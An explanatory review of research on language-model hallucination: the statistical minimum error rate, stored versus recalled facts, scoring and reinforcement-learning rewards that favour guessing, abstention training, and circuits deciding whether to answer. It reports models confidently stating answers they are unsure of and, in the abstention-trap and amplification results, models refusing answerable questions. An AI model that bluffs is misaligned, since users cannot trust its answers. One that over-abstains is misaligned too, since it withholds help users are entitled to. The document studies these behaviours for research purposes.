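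They then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies, repeating some examples to deliberately damage the models' calibration. When 28 percent of the biographies appeared once, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut T5-Small's false statements by about 40 percent. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

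In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. Miscalibration lowers the theoretical minimum, but it doesn't by itself make a model more truthful. Repeating examples can also make a model produce the repeated facts too often. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study. Nobody has run a comparable one on the full pretraining of a large model.

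### When unseen facts are not arbitrary

The birthday argument depends on facts being independent, but real facts often aren't. For example, a surname may suggest a nationality, and a chemical formula may suggest a material's properties. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) makes a similar distinction between rules, which transfer to new cases, and individual facts, which a model has to memorize.

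Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model could almost never discover anything, because every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and almost all are false. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If each has an even chance of being true, a model that writes them will make one discovery for every hallucination. In tests on materials and DNA sequences, models whose training sets had more facts seen only once correctly predicted more results published after their training data ended. So a high singleton rate doesn't necessarily mean that every statement about something unseen is wrong.

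The idealized setting also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the training text answers, and that each fact has a single wording. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. A biography with one false date counts as an error, just like one that is false throughout. Errors in real training text add to the minimum error rate, because a pretrained model can learn to repeat a common misconception.

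### Why the minimum doesn't bind a finished assistant

Post-training can change a model's behaviour in a way that is consistent with the theorem. Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions with a date, but an assistant always replies "I don't know" and so makes no errors. The classifier accepts all of the assistant's replies but none of the training answers, so $\delta$ is 1 and the theorem's minimum falls below zero. A more useful assistant would abstain only on questions it can't answer, and $\delta$ would still be large enough to allow fewer errors.

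Some evidence suggests that post-training reduces calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning. Those results measure confidence in the options A to D, not $\delta$, so they support the idea only indirectly. If an assistant still invents birthdays, it may be partly because later training rewarded guessing.

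### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, at least for systems that can abstain. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. This program never hallucinates, but it isn't very useful as an assistant.

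*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues the opposite, that even an arbitrarily large model would have some irreducible rate of hallucination, and that gaps in the training data only add to it. The usual argument from computability theory lists all possible models and all possible questions, and defines the correct answer to question number $n$ as something other than what model number $n$ answers. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. Some real problems are also impossible for any program to solve, such as determining, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop.

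These results are correct, but they show only that no model can answer every question correctly, not that every model must state falsehoods. If "I don't know" is an acceptable reply, a model could avoid all falsehoods by giving that reply to every question it can't solve. Those who think hallucination is inevitable can fairly respond that a model may not recognize all of those questions, and that abstaining whenever there is any doubt would make it useless. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much usefulness one may give up to avoid falsehoods.

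Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study an algorithm that sees valid strings from an unknown language and must produce more. They show that for some uncountable collections of possible languages, any successful algorithm must keep making errors indefinitely, although the errors can become so rare that their share falls to zero. For any countable collection, some algorithm stops making errors after a finite time. These results give no reason to expect any particular error rate from a chatbot.

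### Does the transformer cause it?

Kalai and Vempala argue that their minimum hallucination rate does not come from writing one token at a time, because any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-token probabilities, with the same training loss. They are replying to the explanation that a model hallucinates because it may begin a sentence that has no true ending and then have to finish it. The minimum does not depend on the transformer either, so a different design trained to predict the same text equally well would face it too. They accept that a transformer's limited computation may cause further errors.

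Theorem 1 covers those errors too, because a poor model is also a poor classifier. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from only the previous two. Such a model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". In both cases its only input is "out of", so if the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. More training text wouldn't help, but a model that uses more of the preceding words would easily get both right.

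In a modern example, DeepSeek-V3 makes mistakes when counting the letters in a word, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts them reliably by spelling the word out first. If the two models had similar training data, missing facts can't explain the difference. The critics are right about errors like miscounted letters, but not about errors on private birthdays.

### Facts that are stored but not recalled

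A fact can appear in the training text without ending up in the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter under ideal training, and perhaps up to 3.6. At 2 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits. A birthday without the year takes about 8.5 bits, so the model could store nearly 1.9 billion birthdays if it stored nothing else and needed no space to record whose they were. *The Cost of Compression* (2026), which derives a limit on accuracy from finite memory, also leaves out the space needed to record which fact belongs to whom. It tested the limit on invented facts and doesn't offer it as a rule for parameter counts.

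Storage may no longer be the main problem for the largest models, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts, including that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name and asked it to continue the passage or to answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They counted it as known if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions asked without the passage, two with the club as the answer and two with the band.

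GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without reasoning and 11 to 12 percent with it. Gemma 3, a family of smaller open models, failed to store 85 percent of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23 percent at 27 billion.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a model needed to pass only one test of storage but all four tests of knowledge. The comparison between popular and obscure facts is more convincing because it uses the same tests for both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6 percent of the stored popular facts but only 63.3 percent of the stored obscure ones.

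GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the original passage and 74 percent when it ran in reverse. When given multiple-choice options, the models did no worse on reverse questions, so they could often recognize an answer they couldn't produce.

These findings are compatible with the estimate from facts seen once, because the training text probably contains several copies of even an obscure Wikipedia page, while a private person's birthday may appear in one obituary or nowhere. Calderon and colleagues caution that their results may not extend beyond Wikipedia.

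### Testing a single wrong answer

An investigator who knows the correct answer can check whether the model had stored it, most easily by turning reasoning on and asking again several times. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5 to 20 percent of those they hadn't stored.

The meaning of a retry with reasoning depends on how common the fact is. Suppose that, out of 100 Wikipedia facts, 30 are stored but hard to recall and 4 were never stored, and that reasoning lets the model get half of the first group and a tenth of the second right. Then 97 percent of the facts it gets right on the retry were stored, but so were 81 percent of those it still misses, so a failed retry is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. For details about obscure people, the counts might be 5 stored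 but hard to recall and 60 never stored. At the same rates, only 29 percent of the facts it gets right would have been stored, and the rest would be inferences or lucky guesses. Developers rarely publish their training text, so investigators have to estimate these counts, for example by checking how many independent web pages older than the model state the fact.

With an open model, the investigator can also supply the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) did this with 16 models of up to 72 billion parameters in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. Among answers at least two tokens long, supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. It corrected about two-thirds of errors when the model had ranked that token second to fifth, but less than a third when the model had ranked it below the top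 thousand. Random first tokens made the answers worse.

The hint gives away part of the answer, so a correct completion doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. A model that has to name a British band and is given "Oas" can finish the name with little knowledge of the Boardwalk club. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that began the same kind of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. The models continued the correct ones with more confidence. An investigator can make the same comparison by giving the model the start of another band's name. If the model completes both names with equal confidence, the hint probably supplied the answer.

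## Checking whether later training rewarded guessing

Even if pretraining makes false statements likely, later training could teach a model to write "I don't know" when it lacks a fact or can't recall it. If an assistant still guesses, the reason may be that its training gave credit for lucky guesses and none for abstaining.

### Why a guess never scores below an abstention

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing never lowers the model's expected score and usually raises it.

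Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Some answer must be correct, so if there are finitely many, at least one has a positive chance of being right. For example, guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365.

Subtracting $L$ points for each error changes the calculation. The expected score of a guess is then

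$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > t, \qquad t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

For a model that is 60 percent sure of its answer, and right about being 60 percent sure, the best choice depends on the penalty:

| Penalty for an error | Threshold for guessing | Expected score of the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
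| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention $t$ and an error 0. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ turns these into 1, 0 and $-L$, where $L = t/(1-t)$, without changing which choice is best.

### How accuracy scores can favour the model that guesses

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may score a guess above an admission of uncertainty, because its instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as hallucinations. Several of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers, which also rewards guessing.

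A benchmark can affect a model's behaviour if developers use similar scoring as a training reward or choose models and training methods by accuracy. For example, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. The company's newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. A developer choosing by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, but if each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −4.8.

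When told that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent under the same instruction, while its errors rose to 76.7 percent. Out of every hundred questions, it answered about 62 more than before but got only about 6 more right, so most of its earlier abstentions were on questions it would have got wrong.

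### Putting the scoring rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it includes the scoring for errors and abstentions, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. In February 2026 they tested both kinds on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. The open versions gave credit of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

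The researchers wanted to know which scoring method would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. The table shows each model's average score without and with this check.

| Model | Closed, penalty 0 | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, penalty 0 | Open, penalty 1 |
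|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

All sixteen differences are statistically significant. The notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it is unclear which model that row describes.

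The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy. The first two columns also show how many errors it prevented, because the score at penalty 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of errors. For Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell from 28 to 9 percent of questions while correct answers fell from 71 to 61 percent. The check therefore raises that model's score if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point, and the other three models break even at lower penalties.

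At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, although the prompt included the rule. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, so the rule had some effect. But they evidently overestimated their chances of being right, or didn't apply the rule consistently.

The gain of one or two points on open questions with no penalty for wrong answers is weak evidence about abstention. Abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. A second attempt and a choice between the two would be expected to help anyway.

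Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A model could therefore do well on open-rubric tests and still guess in ordinary conversations.

### Asking again with a penalty

Someone investigating a wrong answer can test for this by stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. Without the consistency check, stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, so the instruction alone can prevent some harmful guesses.

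Suppose a model has given the wrong opening year for a bridge. The investigator can repeat the question in several fresh conversations, adding that a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 9 and "I don't know" earns 0. As a control, the investigator should do the same with a few questions the model reliably answers correctly.

| Result with the penalty | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model abstains on the bridge but answers the control questions | It can hold back when it is unsure, and its default behaviour favours guessing |
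| It gives the same wrong year | It is overconfident, or it has learned a false answer |
| It gives various wrong years | It is guessing despite the instruction |
| It abstains on the control questions too | The penalty has made it cautious about everything |

The first result is consistent with training that rewarded guessing but doesn't prove that this happened. A model might also guess by default because most questions in its pretraining text were followed by answers.

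### Example answers the model could not have known

Fine-tuning on example answers can discourage abstention too, if the examples contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Take an example that answers a birthday question with the correct date, and a model that has no information about the person. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over 365 dates. The training penalty, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, is

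$$-\ln\frac{0.5}{365} \approx 6.59$$

If the model stopped abstaining and spread all its probability evenly over the dates, the penalty would fall to $\ln 365 \approx 5.90$. Training therefore favours a guess even before the model has learned anything about the birthday. With enough repetition, the model may memorize this date, but it may also learn to supply dates for other people it knows nothing about.

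The calculation shows only whether training on one example encourages or discourages guessing. Measuring how far the habit spreads to other questions takes experiments. To find examples that may teach guessing, a developer can ask the pretrained model each question several times before fine-tuning. If it never gives the right answer, the developer can remove the example or replace its answer with "I don't know". *TIAR*, a 2026 paper on teaching models to abstain, describes a related approach that trains the model on several possible answers to each question so that it learns when to answer "I don't know" instead.

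### Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change the advantage's sign.) Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

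If a group contains one correct answer, two wrong answers and one abstention, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each, so training discourages the abstention as much as the errors. If the group has no correct answer, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training therefore discourages abstaining only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. This can explain invented answers to questions it never gets right only if the habit of guessing spreads to those questions.

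OpenAI's figures from April 2025 fit this account, but they also fit other explanations. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) compares three reasoning models on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

| Percent of questions | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44 | 51 | 79 |
| PersonQA, correct | 47 | 59 | 36 |
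| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16 | 33 | 48 |

OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims than o1, and so gets more right and more wrong. If the PersonQA rates are shares of all questions, o1 left 37 percent unanswered and o3 only 8 percent. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. It therefore scores higher on accuracy, but subtracting one point for each wrong answer would put it below o1, at 26 points to 31.

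OpenAI attributes o4-mini's weaker results to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge, and says the difference between o1 and o3 needs more research. All three models had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

Later reasoning models have moved in both directions. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card presents GPT-5's reasoning model as the successor to o3 and reports significant advances in reducing hallucinations. GPT-5-mini often abstains on SimpleQA, which also shows that a reasoning model need not answer every question.

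Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, tended to answer more questions than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports its results without web search on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics. Its accuracy was 11 percent higher than Opus 4.8's, and its hallucination rate was 6 percent higher. Its net score, correct answers minus errors, was also higher, at 0.49. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

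If those increases are percentage points, Opus 5 scores 5 points higher than Opus 4.8 when each error subtracts 1 point. When each error subtracts 3, it scores 7 points lower, because the additional errors subtract 18 points and the additional correct answers add only 11. The older model might therefore be preferable where errors are serious, as in a pharmacy.

Other Claude models show the same tension between accuracy and avoiding hallucinations. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and that its net score is slightly lower. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

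A model can guess more on trivia without guessing more on other tasks. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude had to work out the right command for an unfamiliar program, and could either read the documentation or guess. Opus 5 did better than every earlier Claude model and came close to a perfect score. The results may differ from those on trivia because the model could look up the answer in this test.

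### Training a model to abstain

*TruthRL* (2025) changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. In a group with three wrong answers and one abstention, the average reward is −0.75, so the abstention has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. Training therefore favours abstaining.

More generally, suppose a group of $n$ answers contains $c$ correct ones and $w$ wrong ones, and each error costs $L$. The advantage of an abstention is

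$$\frac{Lw - c}{n}$$

Abstaining has a positive advantage when the share of attempts that are correct, $c/(c+w)$, is below $L/(1+L)$. This is the same threshold as before, applied to the model's actual success rate instead of its confidence. With a penalty of $L = 1$, the advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

*TruthRL* found that, during training, abstentions became more common in groups with only errors and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer. *TIAR* cites a 19.1 percent reduction in hallucinations from this kind of three-level reward.

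A model that abstains to avoid errors will unavoidably give up some correct answers. If a well-calibrated model is 60 percent sure of its answer to each of a hundred questions, and the penalty for an error is 3, its best policy is to abstain on all of them. This avoids 40 errors and gives up 60 correct answers. A user who finds that too cautious needs a lower penalty, because better training toward the same penalty would give the same result.

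Training can also do more harm than this. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can make a model abstain too much early in training. Its answers are still often wrong then, so groups of errors and abstentions dominate, and the model learns to abstain before it has learned to answer. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap" and reports that it can stop accuracy from improving or even lower it. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal, so the group gives the model no signal to start answering again. The title of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) names a further danger, that the term meant to keep the model close to its earlier version can also fail.

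Varying the credit for abstaining by question can help avoid excessive abstention. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for agents that search for information. It first estimates the probability $p$ that a version of the agent that never abstains gets each question right. An abstention then receives $1-p$, a correct answer 1 and an error 0. If $p$ is 0.3, abstaining receives 0.7 and answering receives 0.3 on average, while if $p$ is 0.6, abstaining receives 0.4 and answering averages 0.6. The method also adjusts the credit during training if the agent starts to abstain too much or too little.

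That method still fixes the basic threshold at 50 percent, which suits some uses better than others. *TIAR* describes another method, in which the user chooses a threshold $t$ and an abstention earns $2t-1$. If correct answers earn 1 and errors −1, a guess with probability $p$ of being correct earns $2p-1$ on average, so the model should answer only when $p$ is above $t$. A hospital could then set $t$ to 0.9 and a quiz app could set it to 0.2, using the same model.

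Results from several models and datasets suggest that the trade-off can be acceptable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that giving models moderate credit for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss in performance, particularly in larger models. Fine-tuning on examples of abstention beforehand also helped models abstain when they should, when done carefully.

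### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues have proved that right-or-wrong scoring makes guessing the best policy. Only data can establish whether this is why today's assistants guess. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk. The open-rubric experiment added data, but it compared the scores of finished models and didn't train any.

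The abstention trials are better causal evidence, because they changed the reward and behaviour changed with it. They make it very plausible that right-or-wrong rewards can keep models guessing. They don't show that public benchmarks led the large developers to use such rewards, or to reject methods that would have reduced hallucination.

Differences between companies suggest that benchmarks are only part of the explanation. The results above imply that Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of SimpleQA questions and Gemini 3 Pro on about 1 percent when the prompt gave no scoring rule. Both developers faced the same leaderboards, so much of that gap must come from something else, such as their training choices or how much each model knew. Incentives alone also can't easily explain the negative scores at high penalties, because the prompt had already made abstaining the better choice on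 doubtful questions. A model that overestimates its accuracy will keep guessing even when wrong answers are penalized, until training also corrects its confidence.

A direct test would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same questions, one with right-or-wrong rewards and the other with a penalty for errors. Researchers would then give both copies ordinary questions with no scoring rule. If the first copy guessed more, its reward would be a cause of the extra guessing. To test the claim about leaderboards, researchers would need a developer's internal records to see whether the developer had rejected methods for reducing hallucinations because those methods also lowered accuracy.

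## Locating the decision to answer instead of abstaining

A reply that starts with "The" usually goes on to give an answer, while one that starts with "Unfortunately" is probably an abstention. To find out which parts of a model influence whether it answers or abstains, researchers read its activations before it writes anything, or change them and see whether the reply changes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

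Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognizes a name. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a residual-stream vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

At any one token, most of the activations $a_j$ are zero. Researchers call a direction $d_j$, together with its activation, a feature.

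The team asked Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, in all four categories. For example, a known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and an unknown-name feature responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

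Adding the unknown-name direction to the residual stream made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, while the unmodified model abstained on only some. Adding the known-name direction reduced abstentions only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. Preventing the model from writing anything along the unknown-name direction reduced abstentions a lot. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual-stream vector, which is a drastic change.

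The directions came from the pretrained model but worked in the chat version. This suggests that post-training connected abstention to a signal that was already there.

The same signal seems to affect recall. Certain attention heads, which copy facts from the name to the end of the question, gave less weight to unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction to a question about a known name, those heads gave less weight to that name too. The intervention may therefore cause the model to abstain partly by making the fact harder to retrieve.

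Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and it responded with an apology instead of an answer. A group of "can't answer" features was active. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for familiar names and answerable questions suppress them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive and the model answered "Basketball".

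Strengthening the "known answer" features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Weakening them during the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model abstain about Jordan. The changes that did work had to be large compared with the features' natural activity. The researchers probably identified only part of the mechanism.

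This arrangement can go wrong when a model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Asked the same about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, it abstained. Several known-name features were weakly active in the Karpathy question, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model abstain. This is only one example, but the error arose without intervention, and the suppression weakened existing activity rather than adding new activity.

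### Measuring the preference before the first token

Questions can be unanswerable without containing an unfamiliar name. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, therefore measured a model's general preference for answering. They drew up a list of 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. If $z_{c^*}$ is the highest logit among the answering tokens and $z_{a^*}$ the highest among the abstaining ones, the commit-abstain margin for a question $x$ is

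$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

A positive margin means that the model prefers to answer.

On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25. At temperature 1, the best answering token was therefore $e^{3.25} \approx 26$ times as probable as the best abstaining token. Greedy decoding would always answer, and sampling would rarely choose that abstaining token. For greedy decoding to abstain, something in the model would have to lower the margin by more than 3.25.

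The margin concerns only one token, so it could be a poor guide to the whole reply. Nguyen and colleagues found that it agreed with the complete reply 97.6 percent of the time. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then reversed itself.

The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. KUQ contains questions that nobody has a definite answer to, such as unsolved research problems. SQuAD 2.0 asks about a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue questions take several steps to answer, and the unanswerable ones lack one of the necessary documents. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. But the models favored answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 percent for Gemma 3 4B.

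On average, the same ten models also preferred to abstain on about 29 percent of the answerable questions, so being too eager to answer doesn't fully explain their errors. Lowering every margin by the same amount would prevent some hallucinations, but it would also make the models abstain on more questions they should answer.

### Dividing the margin among components

Because every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, the margin can also be written as a sum. If component $k$ adds the vector $c_k$, and $u_t$ is the row of the final matrix that produces the logit for token $t$, then

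$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = (u_{c^*} - u_{a^*}) \cdot c_k(x)$$

A positive $v_k$ pushes toward answering and a negative one toward abstaining. $\kappa$ is the combined contribution of the original token vectors and constant terms. The final layer also rescales the stream, and the calculation holds that scale fixed.

The published figures for the Qwen example include the total of +3.25 but not the separate contributions. Both are available for an example in which Llama 3.2 3B answered yes to an open research question, whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. One MLP layer about two-thirds of the way through the model contributed +8.27 to the margin. Later MLP layers contributed −2.29 and −2.73, and after other, smaller contributions the final margin was +7.94.

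On average, the running total of contributions toward answering rose over roughly the first 80 percent of the layers, whether the model went on to answer wrongly or abstain correctly. The total then fell sharply when the model abstained. When the model answered wrongly, the total kept rising until about 90 percent of the way through the layers, then fell. This is good evidence that the difference appears late, but the total counts only each component's direct effect on the logits, and an early layer can also matter by changing what later layers compute.

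### Finding the circuit by opening and closing gates

A component can make a large contribution to every question without helping to tell them apart. To find the components that matter for the distinction, Nguyen and colleagues adapted a method called causal head gating:

1. They chose 72 to 87 candidates in each model, based on how much their contributions differed between answerable and unanswerable questions.
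2. They multiplied each candidate's output by a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), and left the model's own weights unchanged.
3. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
4. Starting from the result, they trained the gates twice more, once with added pressure to open them all and once with added pressure to close them all.

With $y = 1$ for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one, the training loss for a batch of $B$ questions is

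$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_x (2y-1)\,\Delta(x \mid G) - \lambda \sum_k \text{clip}(g_k), \qquad G_k = \sigma(g_k)$$

Here $G_k$ is the gate and $g_k$ is the number that training adjusts. Because of clipping, moving $g_k$ past a fixed limit has no further effect. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gates open and a negative one pushes them closed. In step 3, $\lambda$ is zero.

They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close it, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open it. They left out gates that followed the pressure, and required the same result in at least eight of ten runs from different starting points.

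They call the remaining components the Commit-Abstain Circuit. It contained 2.0 to 11.8 percent of a model's components (median 5.2 percent), and about a quarter of the circuit's components were MLP layers. The circuit's contributions alone gave the same preference as the full margin on 88 percent of questions. By 60 percent of the way through the layers, every model had more components promoting commitment than abstention, though the ratio was as low as 1.4 to 1 in Gemma 3 12B. In the three models where they compared average positions, the abstention-promoting components came later on average by 2 to 14 percent of the model's depth, so the two groups overlap considerably.

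The group names can mislead, because the gates respond to the difference between a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, not to whether it pushes toward answering. In the paper's example, a component contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes toward answering in both cases, but counts as abstention-promoting because closing its gate helps separate the two kinds of question. By the same rule, a component that contributes −0.5 on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, even though it pushes toward abstention and does so more strongly on unanswerable questions, as a useful abstention signal should.

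This probably explains why removing all the commitment-promoting components surprisingly changed 31.7 percent of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4 percent the other way. The AUC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen components. The group evidently includes much of what enables these models to recognize an unanswerable question. The running totals are therefore better evidence than the component labels for the account in which early components build commitment and later ones correct it too weakly.

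### Turning components up

Moderately amplifying the components had effects that fit their labels better. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect.

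Amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold eliminated most needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting components a thousandfold left most false answers in place. The researchers take this as evidence that the corrective signal is inherently too weak.

A simpler possible explanation is that extreme amplification damages the model and makes it prefer a nonsensical token. Under the definition of the margin, only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so a nonsensical token would almost certainly count as an answer. In Qwen 3.5 4B, the false-answer rate fell from 38.0 to 14.7 percent at threefold amplification but returned to 38.0 percent at a hundredfold. If the signal were just too weak, it is hard to see why amplifying it would work at threefold and stop working at a hundredfold.

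### What the trained policy corrects

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier to decide whether a model should answer, using the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It made the right choice on 81.4 percent of test questions, 12.2 points more than the sign of the margin, which was right on 69.2 percent. A classifier of the same size that used components outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the circuit's components contain useful information that their sum loses. A simpler linear classifier beat the margin by 10.6 points.

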